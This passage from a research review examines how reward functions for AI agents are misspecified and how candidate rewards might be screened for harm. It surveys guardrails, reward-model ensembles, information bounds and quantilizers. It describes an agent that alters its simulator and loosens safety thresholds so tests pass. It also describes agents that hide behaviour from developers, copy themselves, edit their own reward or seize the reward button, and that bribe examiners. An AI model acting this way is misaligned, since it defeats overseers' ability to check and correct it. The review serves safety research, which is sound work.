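if the true reward function is in the set and the new policy never leaves the situations that the reference policy covers. G is the new policy's gain in written reward, and D measures how differently the two policies distribute their time. Both rewards are in units of their standard deviation under the reference policy. With G = 2 and D = 8, the guaranteed change is a gain of 0.93 if r is 0.9, but a loss of 1.03 if r is 0.4. The same policy can therefore be a safe improvement or a gamble, depending on a correlation that nobody can measure directly.

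The set places no limit on how bad the reward can be in situations the reference policy never visits. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such a broad set can make the agent too cautious and produce implausible worst cases. They offer a second version that allows only weighted sums of known features, with no negative weights. This screens out candidates such as R4, provided that the features don't include movement itself.

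Both versions did better in the worst case than a method that penalizes departures from the reference policy, as expected, since they optimize for the worst case. A more informative test used a true reward function with features that the agent had not seen in training. The unrestricted version lost little, while the feature-based version performed worse than before. Narrowing the candidate set makes the worst case more realistic, but it can also exclude the true reward function, leaving the agent unprotected against outcomes that are bad under it.

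### Refusing actions that a plausible hypothesis calls harmful

A designer can also draw the line by plausibility. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a guardrail, a program that checks each action and rejects it if the risk of harm is too high. It works with hypotheses about the world, each of which assigns every action a probability of harm. The guardrail ranks them by posterior probability and keeps a hypothesis if

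its probability ≥ α·(its own probability + the probabilities of all those ranked above it)

It then rejects an action if any hypothesis it has kept gives a probability of harm above a limit C.

In the household robot example, each candidate is a hypothesis about whether a close pass is harmful, and R4 has a probability of one in a million. The ratios are 1 for R1, 0.44 for R2, 0.1 for R3 and about 0.000001 for R4. With α = 0.05, the guardrail keeps R1, R2 and R3, so R3 can block the close pass but R4 can't stop the robot. With α = 0.2, the guardrail also drops R3 and allows the close pass.

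Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is below δ times the prior probability of the true hypothesis, the guardrail keeps that hypothesis at every step with probability at least 1 − δ. As long as the true hypothesis is kept, the true probability of harm never exceeds the highest estimate among the kept hypotheses. The proof holds even when the data depend on the agent's earlier actions. A stronger result for independent observations does not require α, but it holds only after an unspecified amount of data.

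The proof assumes that the true hypothesis is in the set and that the guardrail can compute the posterior exactly. The designer also needs data that carry information about harm, and the paper leaves the source of such data to future work.

The guarantee requires more caution as the set grows. With 1,024 equally likely hypotheses and δ = 0.05, α has to be below about 0.00005, so even very unlikely hypotheses can block an action. The paper's experiment uses a set of this size. An agent chooses among ten options up to 25 times, and a hidden string of ten binary digits determines the options' average rewards. The game ends in an explosion if a reward exceeds a threshold, so the options with the highest average rewards are also the most dangerous.

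Over 10,000 games, a guardrail with α near 0 rejected almost every action, which led to few explosions and little reward. With α near 1, it rejected few actions, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as a simpler guardrail that used the average probability of harm, sometimes better and sometimes worse. So the experiment gives little reason to prefer the more complicated rule at settings where the agent can still act.

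The limit C applies to one action at a time, so risks accumulate. If each of 25 actions carries a 10 percent risk, the chance of at least one explosion is 93 percent, even when the guardrail's estimate of each risk is exact.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) develop the idea for a system that learns to predict but never receives a reward for the effects of its predictions. Its guardrail withholds an answer if the predicted odds of harm with the answer exceed the odds without it by a set factor. For example, if the predicted probability of harm is 10 percent with the answer and 11 percent without it, this rule does not block the answer.

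According to the paper's main theorem, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most C_bad·R_shell. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, and C_bad is the factor by which training can increase that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers are small but do not measure either in a working system. The theorem also does not cover harm from mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, such as the household robot's ignorance of the child.

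### Ensembles of reward models

When the candidate reward functions are neural networks, developers can train several and treat them as a sample of the plausible ones. For language models, they train an ensemble of reward models that each score replies. The system can use the average score, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for how much the scores differ.

How much this helps depends on whether the models make different mistakes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a standard formula for the number of independent models that an ensemble of J models is worth:

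J / (1 + (J − 1)·ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between their errors.

| Correlation of errors | 5 models are worth | 100 models are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If the child was half hidden in the training videos, all the models may rate the close pass 10 points too high. Their average and lowest scores are then also 10 points too high, so the models can be seriously wrong even when they disagree little. Afrin and Shihab prove that no one can detect such an error from the scores alone, because the scores would be identical if the close pass really were worth 10 points more.

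Searching for high scores makes this worse. Suppose a system generates K replies and uses the one with the highest average score across the ensemble. Apart from a constant offset, the selected reply's score exceeds its true quality by at most √(2v·ln K) on average, where v bounds the variation of the ensemble's average error. Raising K from 10 to 1,000 increases this limit by a factor of 1.7. Adding models to the ensemble lowers v, but not below the part caused by errors the models share.

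In experiments reviewed by Afrin and Shihab, ensembles often reduced reward hacking, especially when the models already differed before developers trained them to score replies, but errors shared by all the models remained. In a language-model test by Liu and colleagues, an ensemble showed only a limited improvement over the reference policy and did worse than their method in the worst case. The "true" reward in that test came from a larger language model, so the test measures how well the methods match that model's judgement, not what people want.

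Several variants use less compute or add caution. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles whose models share most of one network and differ only in their final layers. It also cites a comparison in which ensembles worked better against reward hacking when each model had its own small set of trained adjustments. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) studies pessimistic scoring for systems that choose among many replies. Its formal analysis assumes that the learned reward errs only on unfamiliar features. The case of the half-hidden child violates this assumption, because the networks err on videos they were trained on.

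To find an error that the whole ensemble shares, developers need a check from outside it, such as a stronger model's judgement of the same replies. Afrin and Shihab show that a single outside judge's random mistakes look exactly like a shared error. They propose using two judges whose mistakes are unrelated, such as a program that verifies answers exactly and a separate language model. The covariance between the ensemble's errors as measured by each judge removes the judges' noise and leaves the errors that the reward models share.

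## Whether a candidate set can be shown to be free of harm

Two outside judges can expose an error that a whole ensemble of reward models shares, but only on the replies they evaluate. To show that a candidate set is free of harm, a designer needs an argument about behaviour that nobody has examined. Among earlier methods, a rule written into the reward function covers only the harms the designer named, simulation covers only the situations and agents the designer tried, and the Bayesian harm bound holds only if the true hypothesis is in the set. Researchers have looked for more general guarantees, but their results are mostly negative, and each depends on assumptions that a particular system may not meet.

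### When a higher score can never mean worse behaviour

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) sets a very strict standard. Under its definition, a proxy and the true reward function are hackable if some policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable, and raising the proxy reward never lowers the true reward, whatever path training takes.

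Their example is a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean. Suppose the attic, bedroom and kitchen are each truly worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that ignores differences in value can also be unhackable or hackable. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning the kitchen alone (2 against 1), although the kitchen is truly worth more (3 against 2.5).

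These results assume that the robot doesn't choose at random. Suppose instead that it tosses a coin, cleans the attic on heads and does nothing on tails. Under the proxy that leaves out the kitchen, this policy averages 0.5, while always cleaning the kitchen earns 0. Under the true reward, the coin-tossing policy still averages 0.5 but always cleaning the kitchen earns 1, so allowing random choices makes the previously unhackable proxy hackable.

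Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent may use any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward function does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same value. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so each policy is a point in a space of frequencies and each reward function is a direction in that space. If two reward functions have different directions, some small change in policy raises expected reward under one and lowers it under the other. Any set of policies with some volume in this space contains policies that differ in this way. Limiting the agent to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies still leaves some volume. An unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward is guaranteed to exist only for a more restricted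 set, such as a finite list of policies.

A screen that enforced this standard would have to delete almost every candidate except the true reward function and its equivalents. But a hackable candidate need not be harmful. Suppose that in the household robot's first room the true penalty for a close pass is 50, candidate R3 sets it at 20, and there is also a safe route that takes 30 seconds. R3 ranks the dangerous 4-second route above the 30-second route (−24 against −30), while the true reward ranks it below (−54 against −30), so the pair is hackable. But both rank the safe 10-second route highest, so R3 is acceptable in that room.

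Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition may be too strict. It counts good behaviour that the proxy undervalues as well as bad behaviour that it overvalues, and they remark that an agent is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. They add that developers have usually managed to avoid reward hacking in practice. They advise using a learned reward function to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deploying it.

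Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues take a looser definition from Laidlaw and colleagues (2024). Under this definition, a proxy is hackable only if it correlates with the true reward under a reference policy and its best policy earns less true reward than the reference policy does. The guarantee for PBRR described earlier rules out hacking in this sense, so its strength depends on how good the reference policy is.

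### Small errors that optimization finds

A candidate that predicts the rewards of recorded trajectories almost perfectly may still be unsafe, because the agent may seek out the few trajectories on which the prediction is wrong. Accurate prediction is therefore only weak evidence of safety.

Suppose a learner has 10,000 recorded trips, each equally common. It learns the reward of 9,999 of them exactly, and the best of these is worth 5. The remaining trip passes a hidden child and is actually worth −100, but the learner gives it 10. The learner's average error is only 110/10,000, or 0.011. An agent that maximizes the learned reward chooses that trip every time and gets −100 instead of 5.

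The agent's loss is the true reward of the best trip minus that of the trip it chooses. This loss can't exceed the sum of the learner's errors on those two trips, and therefore can't exceed 10,000 times the average error. To guarantee a loss below 1, the designer would need an average error below 0.0001, which is 110 times smaller than in the example. Longer tasks require an even lower average error. Ten successive choices among four actions produce more than a million possible trajectories, and if the data cover them equally, the average error must be below one in a million. If the data leave out some trajectories, even a training error of zero doesn't guarantee a loss below 1.

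The guarantee is stronger if the agent stays close to the recorded behaviour. An agent that takes no trip more than ten times as often as it occurs in the data has an average error of at most 0.11 on its own trips. However, such an agent has less freedom to find a trip better than the recorded ones.

### How much a designer has to convey

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information about people's wishes a proxy must contain before a very capable agent can safely maximize it. In their model, the environment determines the probability that each policy produces each possible outcome. They call the objective consequentialist because the reward depends only on the outcome. An outcome can be a long record of observations, so the model also covers a reward for a whole trip through a room. The true reward of each outcome lies between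 −1 and 1.

The designer first conveys some information about the true reward function, and a proxy is built from that information. The agent then learns what its environment is like and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The designer must therefore prepare for environments that might arise without knowing which one will.

Marklund and colleagues measure how much the proxy reveals about the true reward function by their mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. If everything the designer conveys fits into a message of k bits, the mutual information can't exceed k. The answer to a comparison supplies at most one bit, so the 700 answers used to train Christiano and colleagues' simulated robots supplied at most 700. Information used to screen candidates also counts toward k, including safety labels, written rules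 and corrections after a failed test. A person who only approves or rejects a candidate adds at most one bit each time.

#### Two baselines for catastrophe

Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe by comparing two kinds of ignorance. The contemporary value is the best average true reward of a policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or of people's wishes. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over and lies there. It achieves nothing, but the world stays roughly as it was.

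The primordial value is the best average true reward achieved when a very capable agent maximizes a reward function that contains no information about people's wishes. Suppose an untrained network turns a robot's camera images into scores, and the robot is extremely good at getting high scores. The robot might rearrange the world to produce high-scoring images, in a way that would suit nobody.

Marklund and colleagues have in mind cases where the primordial value is close to zero and the contemporary value is well above it. They call performance catastrophic if the average true reward falls below a threshold between these two values. Such a catastrophe is much worse than leaving the agent idle, but it is not the worst possible outcome.

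#### The bound and the reason for it

The main theorem gives the least information that a proxy needs to keep average performance at or above the threshold V:

information ≥ (1/p) · [V·log₂(V/q) + (1 − V)·log₂((1 − V)/(1 − q))]

Here q is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the reward behind it. For each outcome, take the highest probability with which an agent that knows its environment can bring the outcome about, and average this over the possible environments. The largest such average for any outcome is p. With a threshold of 0.5, the formula gives:

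| q | p = 1 in 1,000 | p = 1 in a million | p = 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2,300 bits | 2.3 million bits | 2.3 billion bits |
| 0.000001 | 9,000 bits | 9 million bits | 9 billion bits |

The number of bits required only quadruples if safe outcomes become ten thousand times rarer, but it grows a thousandfold if each outcome becomes a thousand times harder to attain. Collecting 2.3 million bits at 600 comparisons an hour would take about 3,900 hours, even if every answer supplied a full bit.

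Marklund and colleagues work through a simple case that shows where the factor 1/p comes from. Suppose each outcome has a 1 in 100 chance of being safe, independently of the others. The outcomes are sorted at random into 1,000 groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable, and the designer doesn't know which. The agent finds the attainable group and picks the outcome in it that the proxy ranks highest.

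For this choice to be safe half the time, the proxy must rank a safe outcome first in about 500 of the 1,000 groups. A random ranking would do so in about 10. Naming a safe outcome in one group takes about 6.6 bits, so naming one in each of 500 groups takes about 3,300. The most efficient coding could use somewhat fewer, and the bound for this case is about 2,300 bits. The requirements add up because information about one group is useless in the others. The designer therefore has to plan for 1,000 situations, although only one will occur.

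Marklund and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, replacing the proxy with the expected true reward, given everything the proxy reveals, never worsens the agent's average performance. They also prove that the same minimum still applies, so averaging over the posterior doesn't avoid the bound.

Marklund and colleagues give the practical example of an agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its proxy reward function favors few power cuts and good results in periodic simulation tests. Most power cuts come from protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. A designer can forbid both tricks after discovering them, but the agent can look for others. They estimate that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes.

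The theorem is consistent with some candidates being harmless. If the true reward function is in the set, an agent that maximizes it does as well as possible. But a designer may have no reliable way to select it, or a safe substitute, using the information people can supply.

### Where the bound may not apply

Extending the result from a simple case to a real system depends most on the assumption that outcomes are unrelated. But people don't learn separately for each child in each room that a route is dangerous. Marklund and colleagues prove a second version for outcomes that fall into known groups, where the true reward is the same within each group and the groups are unrelated to each other. The formula is the same, except that p now refers to attaining any outcome in a group.

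They argue that this changes little, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable together or not at all. But the argument depends on how broad the groups are. Suppose each outcome independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, and each group contains a million outcomes. Each group then has a 63 percent chance of containing at least one attainable outcome. With V = 0.5 and q = 0.01, the minimum falls from 2.3 million bits to 3.7 bits.

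Real systems fall between these extremes. The question is whether safe outcomes share features that a learner can recognize in unfamiliar situations. "Nobody is hurt" covers an enormous range of outcomes, but the learner must be able to tell whether it is true even when an agent has altered the simulator or hidden the evidence. The theorem doesn't establish how much information that takes.

Another assumption is that maximizing a random reward function does more harm than acting at random. The humanoid robot example makes this plausible for an agent that can reshape the world. It is less plausible for a robot that can only choose among three routes, where maximizing a random reward function does about as much harm as choosing a route at random.

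#### An objective fixed in advance

The theorem assumes that the designer chooses the proxy before the agent learns about its environment. Simulation tests break this assumption if they show people what the agent would do in the environment where it will work. With the 1,000 groups, testing would reveal which group is attainable, and the designer would need to find only one safe outcome in that group.

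Marklund and colleagues name three ways continual updating could reduce the burden. The designer can give feedback while watching the agent, the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and it can learn from the environment what people want. They leave open when these methods are enough to avert catastrophe. Feedback on completed actions comes too late if the first bad action is irreversible, and the agent's reports are a poor basis for feedback if it gains by misleading people.

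#### An agent that finds the best policy

The model also assumes that the agent knows its environment and finds the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Marklund and colleagues say their results apply to "any objective produced by modern industrial AI development pipelines", but this claim is about objectives and doesn't imply that present systems are catastrophic. They point out that developers often stop training early and then freeze the system, so the deployed system isn't explicitly maximizing a consequentialist objective. Some researchers worry that it may act as if it were, a question Marklund and colleagues leave to future work.

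### How limiting the agent can help

A weaker agent can benefit from a proxy that would be disastrous for a stronger one. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however few bits the designer can convey, there is some proxy and some level of optimization at which the agent does better on average than the contemporary value. They call this result Goldilocks' Law. The proof assumes only that some of the policies that look equally good in advance are in fact better than others.

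One model of limited optimization starts from a distribution over harmless but uninformed policies and shifts it towards those with more proxy reward. It multiplies each policy's probability by exp(λ·proxy reward) and rescales the results to add up to one. At λ = 0 the agent ignores the proxy, and as λ grows it approaches the policy with the highest proxy reward.

An invented example has 1,000 equally likely policies. Of these, 500 are dull, with a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 0.5. Another 499 are useful, with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0.7. The last one is disastrous, with a proxy reward of 3 and a true reward of −1.

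| λ | Average proxy reward | Average true reward | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 1.1% |
| 2 | 1.07 | 0.53 | 8.8% |
| 3 | 1.84 | −0.04 | 44% |
| 5 | 2.96 | −0.96 | 98% |

Some optimization helps, but too much removes the benefit. The average proxy reward rises throughout, so a designer who watches only that number can't tell when to stop. Even at λ = 1, where average true reward is highest in the table, disaster is about ten times as likely as with no optimization. Goldilocks' Law concerns averages, so a designer who cares about rare disasters may need to stop before λ = 1.

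Developers of language models already limit optimization by penalizing departures from the starting model and by stopping training early. Both limits also reduce how much the system can achieve. The theorem shows only that a suitable λ exists. A designer still has to find it with tests that reveal true reward, which is the problem the proxy was meant to solve.

### When every setting is dangerous

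In the cases discussed so far, the set might contain a safe candidate that is hard to select. Steven Byrnes (2025) argues in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that some proposals offer no safe candidate. He is responding to *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a preprint by David Silver and Richard Sutton. They expect future agents to learn mainly from their own experience, with rewards based on measurable quantities such as profit, exam results or heart rate.

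Silver and Sutton recognize that pursuing a single quantity wouldn't produce an agent that people can steer. They therefore propose a neural network that selects and combines measurements to suit the user's goal. For the goal "improve my fitness", it might use heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The network would adjust the reward based on how satisfied users say they are. In a podcast, Silver gave the example of a system that makes so many paperclips that people become distressed. The system would detect the distress and switch to a different combination of measurements. Silver said he didn't claim to have the answers and that much research remained.

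Byrnes reads the proposal as a learner that chooses, say, 100 weights, one for each measurement, though he says that the preprint is vague and that he may have misread it. His objection is that the adjustment can't help if every choice of weights is dangerous. He calls such a set "a 100-dimensional snake pit". He supports the premise with examples, all of which assume an agent that is very good at getting what it wants:

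- An agent rewarded for fitness could force its user to exercise, or take the step counter and attach it to a machine that shakes paint.
- An agent rewarded for a Spanish exam result in five years could gather money around the world in case it becomes useful, or bribe whoever runs the exam.
- An agent rewarded for satisfaction could force the user to report being satisfied, and an agent rewarded for signs of happiness could alter people so that they show more of them.

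The last example is a case of the rigging described earlier, since the agent manipulates the feedback that is supposed to correct the weights.

The examples support the premise but don't prove it. A candidate set defined by 100 weights is infinite, and Byrnes has not shown that every choice of weights leads to dangerous behaviour. He offers a method for finding a danger once someone writes down a reward function, and he invites readers to test him with one. Whether a choice of weights is harmful also depends on what the agent can do. The fitness reward is acceptable in an app that can only suggest a walk but dangerous in an agent that can lock doors. A designer can therefore check a set only against a stated range of abilities, and the result no longer holds when the agent gains new ones.

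#### Why repeated fixing may stop working

If a boat in a racing game collects points by circling instead of finishing the race, developers can add rewards for following the course. Byrnes expects this cycle of testing and fixing reward functions to keep working for some time and to produce impressive and profitable systems.

According to Byrnes, switching off or editing an agent when it shows certain behaviour will fail once the agent can plan around its developers. An agent that understands how they will respond can hide the behaviour until they can no longer intervene. There may be warning signs first, such as clumsy attempts at deception, but he expects developers to train those signs away and conclude that they have solved the problem. Each fix makes the system look safer without showing whether the agent has changed its aims or only its visible behaviour.

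Removing every harmful reward function from the candidate set would still not prevent failures that come from an agent's value function, its learned estimate of future reward. Many agents choose plans with a value function and receive the actual reward only after acting, so the estimate can differ from the actual reward for a plan the agent has never tried. Byrnes compares this with people who refuse an addictive drug although taking it would feel rewarding. An agent might similarly pursue aims that its reward function doesn't support. If its plan is to copy itself elsewhere or edit its own reward function, a correction afterwards would come too late.

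#### Replies in the discussion

One commenter suggested that developers may have to solve the problem before they can build extremely capable agents, because agents that exploit their reward functions write papers that look good but are wrong, and code that passes tests but does not work. The commenter expected the tools developed for this to help with safety too. Byrnes answered that developers can avoid the problem by withholding a reward until they are sure of the result. For example, they could tell an agent to earn a billion dollars, wait, inspect the accounts and only then press a reward button. He thinks this would work for making money until the agent can seize the button.

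The commenter objected that waiting for people to grade the work loses most of the value of automation. Byrnes replied that a person can recognize a full bank account or a working umbrella without knowing how to produce one. He doesn't think the button would work for alignment research, where people have long accepted arguments that turn out to be wrong. The commenter thinks such work is easier to check than Byrnes does, and they didn't resolve the disagreement.

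Another participant thought that patching would work in the cases developers test but fail in more extreme ones, and that the danger depends on when it fails. A failure before AI systems can automate AI research would force developers to invest in safety, and a failure after the systems have become good at alignment research would leave time to use their help. The participant considered the period between these two points dangerous. Someone else replied that AI companies have not learned from their failures so far.

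Another reply on Silver's behalf was that developers will be able to work on the problem before any system can do irreversible damage. Byrnes responded that nobody knows whether the problem has a solution until someone finds one. He guesses that a suitable reward function and training environment exist, partly because some capable and ambitious people have good values. He claims only that nobody has yet produced a plan with strong reasons to expect it to succeed.

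One critic found the example of forced exercise unrealistic because an agent in training would receive negative feedback long before it could force anyone to do anything. The critic expected stranger failures, in which the agent learns a complicated proxy for reward that fails in new situations. Byrnes replied that a chess program that learns early on that losing its queen is bad can still discover queen sacrifices later, because a good learning algorithm keeps exploring. This is a fair point about agents that keep learning after deployment, but if developers freeze the agent after training, the kind of failure the critic expected seems at least as likely as the one in the example.

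### How common harmful reward functions are

Skalse and colleagues cite a result by Turner and colleagues (2021) which suggests that, for very capable agents, more than a few candidates are harmful. It states that optimal policies tend to seek power, meaning they keep many options open, in most environments and for most reward functions. This matters because a designer might accept some risk of selecting a harmful candidate if there were only a few.

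Suppose a robot can either let someone switch it off or stay on and go to one of three rooms, and each of these four outcomes is a final state. Its reward depends only on the final state, and each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution. Each state is then equally likely to have the highest reward, so staying on is optimal for three in four reward functions. With 99 rooms, it is optimal for 99 in 100.

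This count covers every possible reward function, but a designer does not draw one at random. If all the candidates give a large enough reward for stopping when asked, none of them favours staying on in this example. Any behaviour is optimal under some reward function, so safe reward functions always exist in principle. The count therefore doesn't measure what share of a carefully chosen set is harmful, or how likely training on human answers is to select a harmful member.

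The theorem is also about optimal policies, and agents in training often learn policies that are far from optimal. Nick Bostrom and others further claim that power-seeking makes even slight errors in a reward function potentially catastrophic, but Skalse and colleagues say that nobody has established this rigorously. There is still reason to be suspicious of any part of a candidate set that the designer has left to chance. If the answers and restrictions don't constrain how candidates value being switched off, the candidates that fit them may resemble random reward functions in that respect, and most of those favour staying on.

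### Rewards that judge actions or thoughts

The strongest negative results concern rewards for outcomes, so designers can try to reward something else. Marklund and colleagues call an objective deontological if it evaluates the agent's actions directly, as when a system learns to imitate people. The agent then gains nothing by causing a distant result, so it has no reason to bribe an examiner five years from now unless people would take that action themselves. But people must know what a good action looks like. They don't need to know this to reward an agent for curing cancer, which is why Marklund and colleagues see outcome-based rewards as the source of both the great promise and great danger of very capable systems.

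Rewarding short-term results is a compromise. An agent rewarded for the next hour of fitness has less reason to seize control over its user's life. Byrnes discusses MONA, a Google DeepMind technique whose developers want to avoid long-term strategies that people don't understand, whereas Silver and Sutton want agents to find them. Byrnes considers MONA too limiting and agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful agents will probably need long-term goals, though he regrets it.

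He puts more hope in rewards that depend on what the agent is thinking. He believes that human brains have such a reward function, in which a person's plans affect what feels rewarding. For example, many people would not enjoy being admired for a proof they had secretly copied, even if nobody ever found out. An AI system's reward function could use a probe, a program that reads the agent's internal computations, to give less reward when the agent plans to deceive someone. Bribing an examiner and passing honestly can produce the same exam result, but the agent's internal computations differ between the two plans.

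This would address a weakness in every screen that judges only behaviour. However, Byrnes says that nobody understands how the human version works, and he offers no design. An agent trained against a probe might also learn to plan in ways that the probe doesn't recognize, which would hide the deception instead of removing it. The designer would then need to show that the probe is reliable on unseen plans, which is as hard as showing the same for a reward function.

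Limiting optimization requires less understanding of the agent. Skalse and colleagues list quantilizers among the alternatives to maximizing reward. A quantilizer ranks the policies in a trusted starting distribution by proxy reward and picks at random from the top fraction. In the example with 1,000 policies, choosing from the top 100 gives an average true reward of 0.68 and a 1 percent chance of disaster. The designer doesn't have to know which policy is disastrous, because picking from the top tenth makes any policy at most ten times as likely as it was in the starting distribution. How much protection this gives depends on that distribution. If one in ten of its policies were disastrous and the proxy ranked all of those highest, the quantilizer would choose a disastrous policy every time.
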